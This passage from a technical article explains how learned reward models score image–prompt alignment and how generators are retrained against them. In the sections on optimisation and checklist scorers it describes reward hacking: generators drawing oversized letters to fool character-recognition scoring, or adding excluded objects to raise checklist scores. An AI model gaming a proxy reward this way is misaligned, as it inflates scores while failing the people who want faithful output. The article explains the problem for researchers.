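# Learned reward models for image-text alignment and their use in training generators

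## Why image generators are trained against a learned scorer

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A reward model, also called a scorer, is a separate network that takes a picture and a prompt and returns one number, which should be high when people would say the picture fits the prompt and looks good. Developers fit reward models to records of human judgements. They then use the scores to pick the best of several finished images, or to retrain the generator to produce high-scoring images more often. Developers can train models that write about images, such as captioning systems, in a similar way.

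Retraining an image generator against a learned score was a research idea in 2023 and is now routine. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), calls reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) a "non-negotiable" stage for leading systems. It also counts at least seven variants of one reinforcement learning algorithm within a single year, so developers agree far more on using reinforcement learning than on how to do it.

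### From noise to image

The dominant generators build an image out of random noise in a series of small steps. In the older formulation, diffusion, developers add a known amount of noise to a real image and train the network to predict that noise from the mixture. Flow matching, which many newer systems use, treats the path from noise to image as a straight line. Write $x_0$ for a sample of pure noise, $x_1$ for a real image and $t$ for a position between 0 and 1. The mixture at position $t$ is

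$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and the direction of travel is $x_1 - x_0$ at every point on the line. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the position and the image's caption $c$. Its training loss is the squared error of its guess at the direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

To make a new image, the system starts with fresh noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction the network predicts, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. In a run of ten equal steps, each step adds a tenth of the current prediction, and the network then makes another prediction from the updated mixture. Early steps mostly determine the content and layout, and later steps fill in detail.

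This loss does not measure whether a finished picture matches its prompt. It averages the error over all the values that make up an existing image, at intermediate levels of noise. Whether a cake has four candles or five changes only a few of those values, while a slight error in the background texture changes many. In principle, a network that reached the lowest possible loss would reproduce the distribution of images that occur with each caption, and would follow prompts as well as the captions describe their pictures. Real networks fall short of that, and web captions are often uninformative or wrong. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds that the pretraining data differ from the prompts users type.

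Better captions and further training on selected images improve a generator up to a point. Wu and colleagues describe a plateau after which more labelled examples bring little improvement. This kind of training teaches the generator to imitate good images, but not which of two acceptable images people would prefer.

### Fitting the prompt and looking good

Image-text alignment, or prompt adherence, is the degree to which an image shows what its text says, including objects, counts, attributes and relations. An image can be visually appealing and still fail to match its prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator trained against a widely used scorer. Given a prompt that specified a "2d, vector illustration, logo" on a white background, the generator produced an attractive photorealistic portrait on a black background.

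Some tools measure only appeal. The LAION aesthetic predictor, as *ReNO* (2024) notes, takes only the image as input, so it would give the portrait the same score under any prompt. Human comparisons are harder to interpret because they usually record which image someone preferred for a prompt, but not why. The two images often differ in style, visible defects and content at once, and Su and colleagues argue that a scorer can therefore predict many choices correctly from appeal, even if it has little ability to check whether an image matches its prompt.

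### From judgements to a score

In the basic loop, developers sample several images for each prompt, ask people to judge them, fit a scorer to the judgements, and optimise the generator against the scorer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, ran an early version with good-or-bad labels, while Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt. Developers use a scorer because retraining needs a judgement on every image the generator produces along the way, and a fitted network can supply these faster and more cheaply than people can. But the retrained generator makes different images from the ones people labelled, so unless developers collect new judgements, the scorer increasingly has to score images unlike those it was fitted to.

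Comparisons are often more reliable than ratings on an absolute scale, and many scorers learn from preference pairs: two images for one prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $r(x,c)$ be the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$. The model assumes that the chance of people preferring $x_w$ to $x_l$ depends only on the difference in score:

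$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Suppose two images score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring image about 69% of the time.

Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is $-\log P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)$, where $x_w$ is the image people chose over $x_l$ for prompt $c$. If the scorer gives two images 1.2 and 0.4 and people chose the first, the loss is about 0.37 and the update widens the gap a little. If they chose the second, the loss is about 1.17 and the update pushes the scores towards each other, with a gradient more than twice as large. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

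### What the generator maximises

With a scorer in hand, the developer treats the generator as a policy, that is, a source of outputs whose probabilities training can shift. The standard objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D},\, x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of images that the current generator $p_\theta$ makes for prompts $c$ drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which compares the current generator with a frozen reference $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the generator as it was before this training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over images from the current generator. It is zero when the two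 distributions are the same, and it grows when the generator often makes images that the reference would rarely have made. The weight $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

The optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. For a fixed prompt, it multiplies each image's probability under the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose the reference makes the two earlier images, with scores 1.2 and 0.4, equally often. The optimal policy then favours the higher-scoring one by about 2.2 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and by nearly 3,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

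The same arithmetic applies to the scorer's mistakes. An image whose score is 0.5 too high becomes about 1.6 times as likely as it should be at $\beta = 1$, and about 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. Strong optimisation therefore amplifies errors that would hardly matter if the developer only ranked a few images. The KL penalty limits this only crudely, because it penalises distance from the starting model whether the images have become better or worse.

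A proxy reward is a measurable score that training optimises in place of the human judgement it stands for. Here the proxy is the reward model's output, which may match human opinion well on images like those in its training data and poorly on others.

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality people care about stalls or falls. It happens because optimisation raises the probability of any image that scores well, including those the scorer overrates.

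Wu and colleagues report that some image-editing tests used character-recognition software to score edited text. Models could raise their scores by drawing oversized letters, which the software read easily but which spoiled the layout.

### How researchers measure progress

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that a scorer ranks as people did. Guessing gives 50%. Xu and colleagues' scorer reached 65.1%, compared with 54.8% for CLIP, a general-purpose network for matching images with captions. Disagreement among annotators limits how high this figure can go. Two annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs, so even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single annotator at most about 78% of the time. Preference accuracy also ignores the size of the score difference, so a correctly ranked pair counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 3.

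*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests only whether an image generator follows its prompt. It uses 553 prompts written from templates, such as "a photo of" a given number of objects. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counts from two to four, colours, relative positions, and two objects that each have their own colour. An object detector, a network that finds and labels things in an image, checks which objects are present and how many. The benchmark uses the detected positions to check relations such as left or right, and uses CLIP to classify colours. An image passes only if every element is correct. In the original study, the results agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between the annotators themselves.

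That agreement has not lasted. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 new annotations on images from eight generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the automatic score was 44.8% and the human score 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, the scores were 75.4% and 93.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. The detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it labelled a newer generator's table as a bench. *EPIC* (2026) also audited 227 images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them satisfied the prompt.

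A gain of a few points on GenEval is weak evidence of improvement when the generator is already strong. Human raters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 96.7% after a rewriting step expanded the prompts, which leaves almost no room for a higher score. The benchmark is more informative for older generators, but its error was still 5.4 points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 7.4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Retraining can also change a generator's style, and with it the detector's error rate, so even a before-and-after comparison is not entirely reliable. The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts of increasing complexity, up to "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". In December 2025, the best of the eight generators got 35.8% of the prompts entirely right.

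Blind pairwise voting is the usual measure of overall quality. A voter sees two images for the same prompt, without the generators' names, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry formula applies again, but with one strength per generator instead of one score per image. Leaderboards report these strengths as Elo ratings, a scale from chess, at 400/ln 10, or about 174, points per unit of strength. A generator with a 400-point lead over another has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote between them. *3DCodeBench* (2026) uses the same conversion on its voting site for 3D models.

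Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, in an edition that lists models released up to September 2026, ranks OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first with 1195 points. The second-placed model is six points behind, which is within the margin of error of ±9 points. The open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev] has 1000 points. On the standard scale, its 195-point gap to the leader implies that voters would prefer the OpenAI model in about 75% of direct comparisons. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, has 455 points and would win fewer than 2% of comparisons with the leader. As with reward scores, only differences between ratings are meaningful, and ratings from different editions can't be compared. Artificial Analysis listed GPT Image 2 at 1339 in an earlier edition and at 1171 in this one.

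Developers quote such gains as headline results. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a 79-point improvement over the company's previous model on Arena, another voting site, which is equivalent to winning about 61% of comparisons between the two. Voting asks people directly, but each data point requires a human vote, so developers cannot use it to steer training from hour to hour. The rating also depends on which prompts voters submit, and a generator can rank highly while still failing at text or spatial relations.

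## How a network turns an image and a prompt into a score

The Bradley–Terry loss defines the training signal for a scorer, but not how the network computes $r(x,c)$. Designs differ mainly in where they combine the prompt and the image. Some networks compress each into a vector and compare the two vectors. Others use the words to draw information from separate parts of the image, or give a written question about the image to a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input.

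Suppose the prompt is "a black cat on a white chair, with no lamp", and a generator draws a white cat on a black chair in a room without a lamp. The objects are right but their colours are swapped, so a useful alignment score should be clearly lower for this image than for a correct one.

### Comparing two vectors

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which run separately. *CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) uses a version whose image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, passes them through 12 layers and outputs a vector of 512 numbers. The text encoder outputs a vector of the same length for the caption. CLIP's developers trained both encoders on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, raising the similarity of vectors from true pairs and lowering it for mismatched ones.

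Write $u$ for the image vector and $v$ for the caption vector. The score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,c) = 2.5\,\max\!\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\, 0\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which increases as their directions get closer. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale to run from about 0 to 1, because the cosines Hessel and colleagues observed ran from about 0 to 0.4. If the cat picture has a cosine of 0.3, its score is 0.75. One consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute.

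CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on FOIL, a dataset that pairs true captions with copies in which one noun phrase is wrong, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". The true caption got the higher score 87.2% of the time. In the cat picture, however, every noun in the prompt is accurate, and only the pairing of colours with objects, which researchers call binding, is wrong. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on images of two objects, with two captions that differed only in which attribute belonged to which object. CLIP picked the right caption 56% of the time on one synthetic dataset and 51% and 50% on two others, compared with 50% for guessing. CLIPScore would probably rate the cat picture about as highly as a correct one.

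Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text vectors each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine between them doesn't reflect it. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour or other attribute of a named object from either the image vector or the text vector alone. On combinations absent from the training data, the classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate for images and 99% to 100% for text. This partly contradicts the common explanation that compressing a sentence into one vector leaves a "bag of words", a list of concepts without their arrangement.

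Pretraining is a plausible cause. A randomly mismatched caption rarely has the same words in a different order, so the encoders can nearly always tell true pairs from false ones by matching the list of concepts. Training therefore doesn't force them to represent arrangement in the same directions, and a cosine only registers directions that the vectors share. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation of the text vectors, with attribute-swapped captions as wrong answers, and improved binding on several benchmarks without changing the encoders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) lists negation and counting as further weak points, so including "no lamp" in a prompt may do little to raise the score of a room without one.

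### Fine-tuning the two encoders on preferences

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's architecture and retrain its weights on human choices. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) collected these choices through a web application where people typed their own prompts, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The score is the inner product of the image and prompt vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, except that a tie counts as half a win for each image. Training on 583,747 examples took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

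Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) introduced HPSv2 in *Human Preference Score v2*. They hired annotators to rank images by alignment and image quality together. Their dataset has 798,090 pairwise choices, 645,090 of them for training. They updated only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder.

Both scorers predict choices much better than plain CLIP, but the comparisons with people need some care. PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on held-out choices, against 60.8% for the CLIP model it started from and 68.0% for human experts, a result Kirstain and colleagues called superhuman. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who were guessing what a stranger had wanted from a prompt. The test set also has only 500 examples, so the sampling error is about two points, nearly as large as PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the experts.

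HPSv2 reached 83.3% on its own test set but 65.7% on Xu and colleagues' test set. Much of that gap probably reflects the difficulty of the pairs. Wu, Hao and colleagues' test images come from nine generators of very uneven quality as well as from real photographs, and their annotators agreed with each other on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 against version 1.4 they agreed on 65.2%. A preference accuracy therefore means little without knowing how far apart the test images were. (*HPSv3* (2025), a successor, reports 85.4% on the HPSv2 test set.)

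Preference training doesn't seem to improve binding. Winoground, a benchmark of 400 examples, pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. A scorer passes an example only if each image scores higher with its own caption and each caption scores higher with its own image. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time, and people pass 85.5%. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports pass rates of 7.8% for a CLIP model, 6.8% for PickScore and 4.0% for HPSv2. A scorer can do worse than chance because it fails whenever it rates the same image higher under both captions. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore tends to choose more attractive images than CLIP does, sometimes ones that follow the prompt less closely.

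### Letting the words draw on the image

ImageReward, Xu and colleagues' scorer, brings the prompt and the image together before either has become a single vector. Its backbone is BLIP, a network pretrained on several image-text tasks at once. BLIP's image encoder passes on a separate vector for each patch, and its text encoder then uses cross-attention, which works as follows. The network computes a query $q_i$ for each word $i$, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each patch $j$. The word then receives a weighted average of the patch values:

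$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. A patch gets a large weight when its key matches the word's query. With the cat picture, the vector for "black", which already carries some context from "cat", can take in information from the patches that show a white animal. A few fully connected layers at the end turn the combined features into one number.

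Xu and colleagues collected annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 preference pairs. They held out 466 prompts for testing. The network overfitted quickly, and freezing 70% of its transformer layers gave the best results. This way, ImageReward reached 65.1% preference accuracy, about ten points above plain CLIP and equal to the rate at which two annotators agreed.

Most of this gain came from learning on preferences, not from cross-attention. When Xu and colleagues added the same kind of output layers to CLIP and trained it on the same data, it reached 63.0%, which accounts for about eight of the ten points. The other two or so came from switching to BLIP, which also had different pretraining data, so cross-attention may not explain all of them. More annotation helped slowly, with ImageReward rising from 63.1% to 65.1% as the number of training prompts increased from 1,000 to 8,000.

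Results on Winoground are consistent with the architecture having a modest effect. Lin and colleagues found that ImageReward matched both images to the right captions in 42.8% of examples, compared with 27.8% for CLIP. It passed the full test on only 12.8%, which is below chance. Cross-attention lets the network check bindings, but ordinary preference pairs may seldom require it to.

### A score from inside a vision-language model

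VLMs use a much larger language model. Normally a VLM predicts the next word from its hidden state, the vector it computes at the current position. To build a scorer, researchers can replace that final step with a scalar head, a small set of layers that outputs one number, and train it on preference pairs.

LLaVA-Reward, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, scores an image and prompt using Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters. An image encoder converts the picture into visual tokens, which enter the language model before the prompt. Each position in this model can use information only from earlier ones, so the prompt cannot affect how the model processes the visual tokens. The end-of-text token comes last, so it can use information from both the image and the prompt. The scorer uses that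 token's final hidden state, $h_{\text{end}}$.

Zhou and colleagues were concerned that visual detail fades in the later layers. They therefore added one more cross-attention step, called SkipCA, in which $h_{\text{end}}$ supplies the query and the visual tokens $E_x$, taken just before they enter the language model, supply the keys and values. A linear layer $g$ then gives the score:

$$r(x,c) = g\big(\text{SkipCA}(h_{\text{end}}, E_x)\big).$$

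The language model's weights stay frozen. Each criterion, such as alignment, fidelity or safety, has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen ones. By switching adapters, a developer could get a low alignment score for the cat picture and a high fidelity score for the same picture because it is cleanly rendered.

The alignment data include about 70,000 hard negatives, which address the bag-of-words problem more directly than ordinary preferences do. For a well-matched image, Zhou and colleagues found the most similar other prompt in the dataset and trained the scorer to rate the original pairing higher. They made other negatives by substituting similar images. Leaving out all the hard negatives lowered alignment accuracy from 66.1% to 64.5% on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs for multimodal judges.

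LLaVA-Reward's advantage over older scorers on alignment depends on how ties are counted, so it is less clear than the overall claim of state-of-the-art performance suggests. If ties count as errors, LLaVA-Reward scores 66.1% and ImageReward 50.9%. With ties left out, LLaVA-Reward scores 66.2%, ImageReward 64.7%, and an updated HPSv2 70.1%. A version without the SkipCA module scored higher on alignment, at 68.2%, although the module did raise safety accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2%, with ties as errors.

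The 66.1% also comes from a variant that can only compare images in pairs. It assigns each image two numbers, $(a,b)$ for one and $(c,d)$ for the other, and predicts which image people prefer from the sign of $ad - bc$. This can represent circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but it gives no score for a single image. The Bradley–Terry version, which produces an ordinary reward for each image, reached 65.2%.

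### The probability of "Yes"

VQAScore needs neither a new output layer nor preference data. Lin and colleagues insert the prompt into a fixed question: Does this figure show "a black cat on a white chair, with no lamp"? Please answer yes or no. The VLM assigns a raw score $z_w$ to every token $w$ in its vocabulary as the possible next word, and converts these into probabilities. The alignment score is the probability of "Yes":

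$$\text{VQAScore}(x,c) = P(\text{``Yes''} \mid x, q(c)) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}},$$

where $q(c)$ is the question made from prompt $c$. 

Using the probability of "Yes" as the score works better than using the written answer, because VLMs can be heavily biased towards one answer. On a set of Winoground questions whose correct answer was "No", LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80%. Even if a model outputs "Yes" for both the mismatched cat picture and a correct one, it may give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so the correct picture still ranks higher.

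Lin and colleagues trained a VLM for the purpose, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the image and the question can each influence how the network processes the other. It passed 46.0% of Winoground, compared with 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5, where the influence runs only one way. They attribute the higher score to the two-way design, but that can't be the whole explanation, since InstructBLIP, which they also ran with a FlanT5 language model, passed only 28.5%.

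Using a stronger VLM has since helped more than any of these refinements. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose VLM, and it passed 75.5%. With methods that need no training, a developer can switch to a better model as soon as one is available. The score's main weakness is that it covers the whole prompt with one number, so it doesn't identify which detail of a long prompt is wrong in the image and can miss the error altogether. It also doesn't measure the image's appeal, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

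### Splitting the prompt into a checklist

A checklist scorer breaks the prompt into small questions and has a VLM answer each one from the image. *TIFA* (2023) uses multiple-choice questions and defines faithfulness as the share that the VLM answers as the prompt implies. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), also from 2023, has a language model extract the separate claims in a prompt, turn them into yes/no questions and record which depend on which. If there is no cat, the question about its colour automatically fails. For the running example, a list could look like this:

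| Question | Depends on | Answer from the image | Answer the prompt implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | – | yes | yes |
| 2. Is the cat black? | 1 | no | yes |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – | yes | yes |
| 4. Is the chair white? | 3 | no | yes |
| 5. Is the cat on the chair? | 1, 3 | yes | yes |
| 6. Is there a lamp? | – | no | no |

Four of the six answers match, so the score is 4/6. The list also shows which claims failed, which is more detail than any other kind of scorer here gives.

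However, many checklist methods skip the last column and treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. DSG counts the "yes" answers, while Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues' version, averages the probabilities of "Yes". Counting "yes" answers gives the cat picture 3/6 and a perfect image only 5/6. Adding the unwanted lamp would raise the perfect image's score to 6/6. A generator trained against such a score could therefore raise its score by drawing things the prompt excludes.

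Ramos and colleagues measured the effect on NegBench, where the task is to pick the correct caption for a photograph from four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. With Qwen3.5-27B, Soft-TIFA was correct 19.1% of the time and DSG 34.7%. VQAScore reached 84.7% because its single question contains the negation. On captions that only state an absence, such as a kitchen with no people, Soft-TIFA's accuracy was 2.6%.

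Their remedy is to answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and to reward agreement. For one question, let $y_x$ and $n_x$ be the VLM's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" given the image $x$, and $y_c$ and $n_c$ its probabilities given only the prompt $c$. The score for the question is the chance that two answers drawn with these probabilities agree:

$$y_x\,y_c + n_x\,n_c.$$

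Suppose the VLM gives "Yes" for the lamp a probability of 0.05 from the image and 0.02 from the prompt, with the rest on "No". The question then scores about 0.93, whereas Soft-TIFA would give it 0.05. Questions that the prompt leaves open get less weight in the average. The change raised NegBench accuracy to 88.3%. One weakness is that the same VLM supplies both answers, so a shared bias can look like agreement.

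Splitting a prompt can also lose the relations that the checklist should test. Lin and colleagues report that DSG turned "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily" into the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't specify which person is meant. With Qwen3.5-27B, DSG passed 44.5% of Winoground, 31 points below VQAScore on the same model.

Which approach works better depends on the dataset. Ramos and colleagues compared scores with human alignment ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Soft-TIFA did slightly better than VQAScore on one dataset (0.762 against 0.737) but much worse on GenAI-Bench (0.546 against 0.698), whose prompts involve harder logic and comparisons. Averaging the team's corrected checklist with VQAScore gave correlations of 0.780 and 0.720 respectively, so the two seem to make partly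 different mistakes.

### Cost, gradients and use in 2026

A developer training a generator also has to consider the score's speed and whether it is differentiable with respect to the image. A differentiable score has a gradient that shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. Xu and colleagues' training method, ReFL, depends on this gradient. A score that counts hard yes/no answers can't provide a useful one, because the count stays constant until an answer flips and then jumps.

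| Type of scorer | Example | Computation for one image and prompt | Gradient with respect to the image | Detail of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two encoders | CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 | One pass per encoder; about 0.015 s for CLIPScore | Yes | One number |
| Cross-attention | ImageReward | One pass through the image encoder, then one through the text encoder | Yes | One number |
| VLM with a scalar head | LLaVA-Reward | One VLM pass; 0.35 s | Yes | One number per criterion |
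| Probability of "Yes" | VQAScore | One VLM pass; 0.10 s | Yes | One number |
| Checklist, hard answers | DSG | About 10 VLM passes; 0.38 s | No | A yes or no per question |
| Checklist, probabilities | Soft-TIFA | About 6.5 VLM passes; 0.36 s | Yes, for fixed questions | A probability per question |

The times come from different hardware and models, so only some are comparable. Ramos and colleagues measured VQAScore and both checklists on one recent processor with a 27-billion-parameter VLM. Zhou and colleagues, on older hardware, measured 2.81 seconds for VQAScore and 0.35 seconds for LLaVA-Reward. Most of a checklist's time is spent writing the questions, which a developer needs to do only once when scoring many images for the same prompt. A developer can in principle compute a gradient through a large VLM, but doing so takes far more memory than with CLIP.

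The scorers from 2021 to 2023 are now mostly of historical interest as measures of alignment. Ramos and colleagues list rank correlations on GenAI-Bench of 0.17 for CLIPScore, 0.34 for ImageReward and 0.35 for PickScore, about half or less of what VQAScore achieves when it uses a current VLM.

They have lasted longer as training rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists HPSv2.1 and CLIP among the rewards of two reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and AR-GRPO, and PickScore as a reward in a third, Flow-GRPO. The paper's own experiments train a generator against HPS. It lists ImageReward as the reward in earlier methods and names no training method that uses LLaVA-Reward. Reading a VLM's answer probabilities is also current practice, since Hong and colleagues built an additional reward from the probabilities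 of "yes" and "no". *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) still uses the Pick-a-Pic data, fitting separate rewards to the recorded choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

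## Training one scorer on several objectives

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learn only from which image people preferred. Such a choice, like a good-or-bad label, carries at most one bit of information. If people reject a picture made for "two green dogs in a city", the number of dogs, their colour or the setting could be wrong, and the scorer needs many other labelled examples to learn which.

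A scorer trained to predict a single label can also learn shortcuts. In Lee and colleagues' dataset, people rated 70% of the images for colour prompts and 67% of those for background prompts as good, but only 34% for counting prompts and 36% for combinations. A scorer could be right about 65% of the time by guessing the more common label for each type of prompt, without looking at the image. Each image is also labelled for only one prompt, so no example directly shows that a picture of a red dog is right for "a red dog" and wrong for "a green dog".

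A multi-task objective adds further tasks to the main one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}_k ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss on task $k$ and the weight $\lambda_k$ sets its influence. The tasks share most of the network's parameters. An extra task may supply information that the main label lacks, but it may also pull the shared parameters away from what the main task needs. The direct test is to train the same scorer on the same labels with and without the extra task, and some well-known multi-task scorers lack that comparison.

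### Altered prompts as wrong answers

Lee and colleagues combined 25 objects with colours, counts and backgrounds to make about 2,700 prompts. They generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had two people label them. Their scorer takes the image vector and the text vector from CLIP and passes both through a small network, which returns a score between 0 and 1. For an image $x$ made for prompt $c$, with a label $y$ of 1 for good and 0 for bad, the first loss is the squared error:

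$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \big(y - r(x,c)\big)^2 .$$

The second loss, prompt classification, needs no further human work. A simple program changes words in the prompt, so that "a red dog" becomes "a green dog" or "a blue dog". The scorer then has to pick the original prompt $c_1$ from the list $c_1,\dots,c_N$:

$$P(c_1 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,c_1)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(x,c_j)/T}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}} = -\log P(c_1 \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}} .$$

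The temperature $T$ controls how strongly a difference in score affects the probabilities.

Suppose people labelled a picture of a red dog good, and the scorer gives it 0.9 for "a red dog", 0.3 for "a green dog" and 0.2 for "a blue dog". With $T = 0.5$, the three exponentials are about 6.05, 1.82 and 1.49. The original prompt gets a probability of about 0.65, so the classification loss is about 0.44. The squared error is 0.01, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the total loss is about 0.23.

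The squared error pushes the true prompt's score up with a gradient of 0.2 and has no direct effect on the scores for the two false prompts. The weighted classification loss adds 0.35 to that upward gradient and also pushes the false prompts' scores down, with gradients of 0.19 and 0.16.

The experiments used $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. At that temperature, ideal scores of 1, 0 and 0 for three prompts still give the original prompt a probability of only 45%. The classification loss therefore never reaches zero, and it keeps favouring wider score gaps between true and false prompts.

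According to the paper's text, the classification loss covers only images that people labelled good, although the pseudocode applies it to every image. The restriction makes sense because training the scorer to pick the original prompt for a bad image could teach it an error. For example, if the generator drew a green dog for "a red dog", the altered prompt "a green dog" would be the accurate one.

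Lee and colleagues also trained a version without the classification loss. It predicted human preferences on new images less accurately, both for prompts with familiar objects and for prompts with new ones, where the full scorer reached roughly 80%. They show the size of the gain only in a chart, but both versions use the same network and the same human labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding the loss. It doesn't show whether classification is the best use of altered prompts. Treating them as extra examples labeled "bad" might work just as well.

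They then used the scorer to retrain the generator $p_\theta$. Their loss weights the log-likelihood of each generated image by its score and adds an ordinary training term on real images from the pretraining data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big].$$

For each of 120 prompts, nine people compared a set of images from the retrained generator with a set from the original. At least seven of the nine preferred the retrained generator on alignment for 50% of prompts. On fidelity (image quality), at least seven preferred the original for 15% of prompts and the retrained generator for 10%. Some of the retrained generator's images were oversaturated or showed the same object twice, and its images for a single prompt sometimes looked more alike than the original's.

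Fidelity also fell on an automatic measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. FID rose from 13.97 to 16.76, and to 26.59 when the team used only the human-labelled images, without the real images and some additional unlabelled ones.

Lee and colleagues suggest that fidelity fell because the labels mainly concerned alignment and because both the labelled data and the sample of real images were limited. The retraining method probably contributed too. When they left the original generator unchanged and kept the four highest-scoring of 16 images, alignment improved almost as much, with a large majority in 46% of cases, and fidelity didn't fall. Both of the scorer's tasks concern content, so neither would penalise a generator for drifting towards unnatural colours.

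### Three losses before any human judgement

Multi-task training often starts before anyone has collected a preference. ImageReward's backbone comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, who trained one network on image-caption pairs with three losses at once. The first is a contrastive loss. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between the vectors of image $i$ and caption $j$, divided by a temperature. Then

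$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITC}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

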